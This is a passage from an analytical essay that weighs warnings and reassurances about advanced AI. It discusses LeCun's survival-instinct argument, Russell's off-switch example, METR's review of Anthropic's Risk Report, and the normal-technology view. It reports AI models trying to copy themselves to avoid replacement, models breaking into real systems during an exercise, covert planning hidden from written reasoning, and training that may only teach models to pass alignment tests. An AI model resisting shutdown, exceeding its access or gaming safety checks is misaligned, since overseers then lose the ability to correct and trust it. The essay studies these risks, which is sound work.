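| Confident denials that a technology is possible | Some failed quickly | Doubt "never" |
| Powerful general technologies | Serious accidents, from which people learned | Expect harm, but recoverable harm |
| Weaker societies meeting much stronger ones | Often disastrous for the weaker | Lost control may be hard to regain |

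Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* uses the second class. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was right that the methods he knew wouldn't work but wrong that no method would, much as Bar-Hillel was right about the translation programs he knew but wrong about what machines could do. But the story is famous because the denial failed so fast, and people rarely tell stories about the many denials that were correct.

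The first class fits the question of when superhuman AI will arrive well, and it is a good reason to doubt Coxon's "end of the decade". But we can learn very little from it about what such a machine would do once it existed. None of the other classes fits the question of what it would do well, since no earlier technology could make plans. Newport's point about the 1960s is even weaker, because neural networks that learned from examples were an old idea with a disappointing record until 2012.

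### Why nobody can look up a correct forecast of extinction

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to confirm it. Every such forecast on record has therefore either failed or not yet been tested, and this would be true whether the dangers had been tiny or enormous.

Suppose humanity had survived ten dangers that could have killed everyone. The survivors would count ten false alarms whether each danger had a 1% or a 30% chance of causing extinction, so they couldn't tell from the count alone which risk they had faced. They could argue that the lower risk is more likely, because humanity would have had a 90% chance of surviving all ten dangers at 1% each, but only a 3% chance at 30% each. Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is legitimate, because nobody would have been left to observe extinction.

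Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction. This weakens one argument against such forecasts but doesn't support them, and a preacher predicting the end of the world could use the same excuse. A forecast needs support from something survivors can check, such as near misses, smaller disasters of the same kind, or the steps expected to lead to the catastrophe. Most people who expect AI to kill everyone should also expect it to do serious but survivable damage first, and people can check that forecast. The excuse also doesn't apply to Ehrlich's famine or OpenAI's worries about fake news, because plenty of people would have been around to record them.

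### LeCun on the survival instinct

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made another reassuring argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. AI systems, they wrote, "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. They argued that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. They pointed out that orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. They expected AI to disrupt jobs and warfare, but thought that even armies of superintelligent robots would remain under human command.

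The biology is sound, and the animal examples are a fair objection to the view that intelligence always brings ambition. But LeCun and Zador showed only that AI has no reason to acquire a survival *instinct*. Their conclusion that it would not try to survive does not follow.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this objection in an online discussion of the article, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected score is 0.9 points if it leaves its off switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch, so it will disable the switch even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

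LeCun replied that only an incompetent designer would leave out safeguards. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.2 points for disabling the switch. The robot now gets 0.8 for disabling the switch and 0.9 for leaving it alone, so it doesn't disable it. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 30%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.7, and the robot disables it again. The penalty therefore has to be large enough for every situation the robot will meet.

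This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The article said that machines would not defend themselves unless someone gave them a reason to. The reply is that good designers can stop machines from defending themselves. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that is a plan instead of a claim about limits, and it needs evidence that the plan works. The developers of a language model also can't write in a penalty of 0.2, because they don't write its goals directly.

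LeCun and Zador's original argument resembles Bar-Hillel's about everyday knowledge. They knew of one way that creatures come to protect themselves and assumed there was no other.

Later tests also count against the claim that an AI will try to preserve itself only if someone builds that in. In an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, OpenAI models tried to copy themselves to another drive to avoid being replaced by a more obedient model, according to Futurism's *Drive to Survive*. The article adds that the models were probably reproducing patterns from their training data, and that nobody should compare this to a biological drive. That may well be correct, but nobody at OpenAI set out to build self-preservation into the models, and they tried to escape even if they were imitating a fictional computer.

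The tests have not shown that models have a lasting wish to survive. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which persist in every setting and cannot be bargained away, from the narrow goals of software, which depend on context. The evidence so far fits this distinction fairly well. A commenter at Human Progress notes that models that resist shutdown in one set-up comply perfectly when the wording is different. Another commenter correctly replies that a model can be dangerous without a stable drive. The Claude models that broke into real systems, for example, were only trying to finish an exercise.

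So LeCun and Zador were wrong if they meant that machines would never resist shutdown unless designed to, but they may still be right that machines won't want to rule. Their reputations do little to settle the question, because Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with LeCun and Hinton, warns in Fortune of machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

### METR's review and the good behaviour of present models

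Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger its models pose. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. It based this partly on the claim that experience with earlier models makes severe, widespread misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also listed as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic assessed only existing models and did not argue that stronger ones would be safe, though readers could easily draw that conclusion.

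METR reviewed the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

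Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that Anthropic splits each risk into three factors: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 20% chance that nobody would. The risk is

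0.10 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.02%

If a stronger model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold, from 0.02% to 1%. The stronger model could still behave exactly like the weaker one in ordinary use.

Anyone who expects stronger models to be safe because current models are safe is therefore clearly committing the first-step fallacy. Like Dostert's demonstration, tests on current models leave out the hardest case, which for AI safety is a model that could take control and can tell that nobody would stop it. Anthropic's argument also depends on the claim that its models are poor at "covert" action, such as planning without revealing the plan in their written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this claim were false.

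A few weeks without a major incident after release is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In February, METR (2026) judged the sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. By the calculation RAND applied to driverless cars, four weeks without an accident is compatible with accidents as often as one every nine days. METR had other evidence, and millions of uses in those weeks made common faults unlikely, but they were only weak evidence against a fault that appears in rare circumstances.

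Limited capability is also a temporary protection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold in a year. Time horizons measure the length of task a model can finish rather than how much harm it could do, but the two probably rise together. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the danger from automated research was also low, but the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

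The best reply is that nobody has to trust the next model blindly. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating crashes and correcting designs, and AI companies can do the same if each model is only a little stronger than the last. There is some evidence that they are doing this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026, and that newer Claude models did much less harm in the simulated security exercise. Anthropic has also used training meant to produce bad behaviour, which gives it some idea of what failure looks like.

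Finding and fixing faults works only if the company notices the fault, acknowledges it, and makes a fix that removes it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic missed three break-ins during its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a search of old records. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration".

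Fixing a model can also hide its flaws. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment tests. Suppose 20 of 100 models are badly flawed, and a test catches 18 of them. If a company discards those 18, 2 of the remaining 82 models (2.4%) are flawed. If it instead retrains the 18 until they pass, and half the time this merely conceals the flaw, all 100 models will have passed but 11 will be flawed.

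The method has to keep working as models get better at noticing tests. Its success with weaker models is only modest evidence that it will, though none of this shows that it will fail.

### Organisations as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer more cautious reassurance, based on how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they proposed treating AI like electricity or the internet, which they considered "normal" even though both transformed society. They rejected the idea that AI is something like a separate species. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, largely because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine.

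Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited by how slowly people and organisations change. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster while patients still wait years for clinical trials. They don't conclude that AI is safe. They want major reforms of institutions and a range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected defence is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

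The historical record supports these arguments better than it supports any other reassuring argument. Driverless cars took thirteen years to go from DARPA's 2007 contest to a public taxi service, and California could still order them off the freeways in 2026. The number of radiologists grew while software for reading scans multiplied.

But cars and scans may be a poor reference class for other uses of AI. A taxi company needs vehicles, permits and insurance in every city, and a hospital needs a doctor's signature. A company that uses its own model to do AI research needs none of these. According to Mowshowitz, one of the models in Anthropic's August assessment, known only as Model 2, is for internal use and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic could use it without waiting for customers to adopt it or a regulator to approve it. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can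 substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Slow adoption also protects people only from AI that can't affect them until they adopt it. Hugging Face did not choose to use the agents that attacked it. When attackers move quickly, institutional slowness can make matters worse, because a hospital that takes two years to buy new software may take as long to fix its old software.

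Kapoor and colleagues argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks that a program can check from its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. AI companies will face a bottleneck of their own if open-ended research remains difficult for AI. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence against the gap growing. Both findings could be right, since models can improve at such tasks and still write papers that reviewers reject.

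Even if the normal-technology view is right about the typical pace of change, that doesn't settle how bad the worst case could be. Most companies might take a decade to reorganise around AI, and one could still lose control of a model in an afternoon.

### Where the two sides err

People who warn about AI and people who offer reassurance often make the same mistake in opposite directions.

| Error | In warnings | In reassurances |
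|---|---|---|
| First-step fallacy | AI already speeds up research, so it will soon leave people far behind | Models have behaved acceptably so far, so stronger ones will |
| Treating one kind of case as all cases | Every advanced AI will act like an idealised maximiser | Only evolved creatures protect themselves; all AI will spread like driverless cars |
| Assuming no new method | No way of controlling superintelligence will be ready in time | Nobody will find a way to build it |
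| No agreed result that counts as a miss | The catastrophe has no date | "It hasn't happened yet" holds until it fails |

Warnings about AI more often chain together uncertain steps and treat the conclusion as nearly certain, while reassurances more often assume that the technology will stay as it is now. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that claims about superintelligence combine a direction with a speed and a scale. The record of missed deadlines gives sceptics good reason to doubt the speed, but they can wrongly reject the direction too. Believers can make the reverse error and trust their dates because they forecast the direction correctly.

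There has been no serious loss of control to study, so history can't show whether people could recover from the first one. It also can't show whether fixes developed on weaker models will hold for a model that understands those fixes better than its developers do. The forecasters' track records don't help answer either question, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk.

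The dispute over open-ended research should be easier to resolve. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, one of the main reasons for expecting a slow transition will be gone. If reviewers reject the papers for several more years while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, forecasts of runaway self-improvement will look much weaker.
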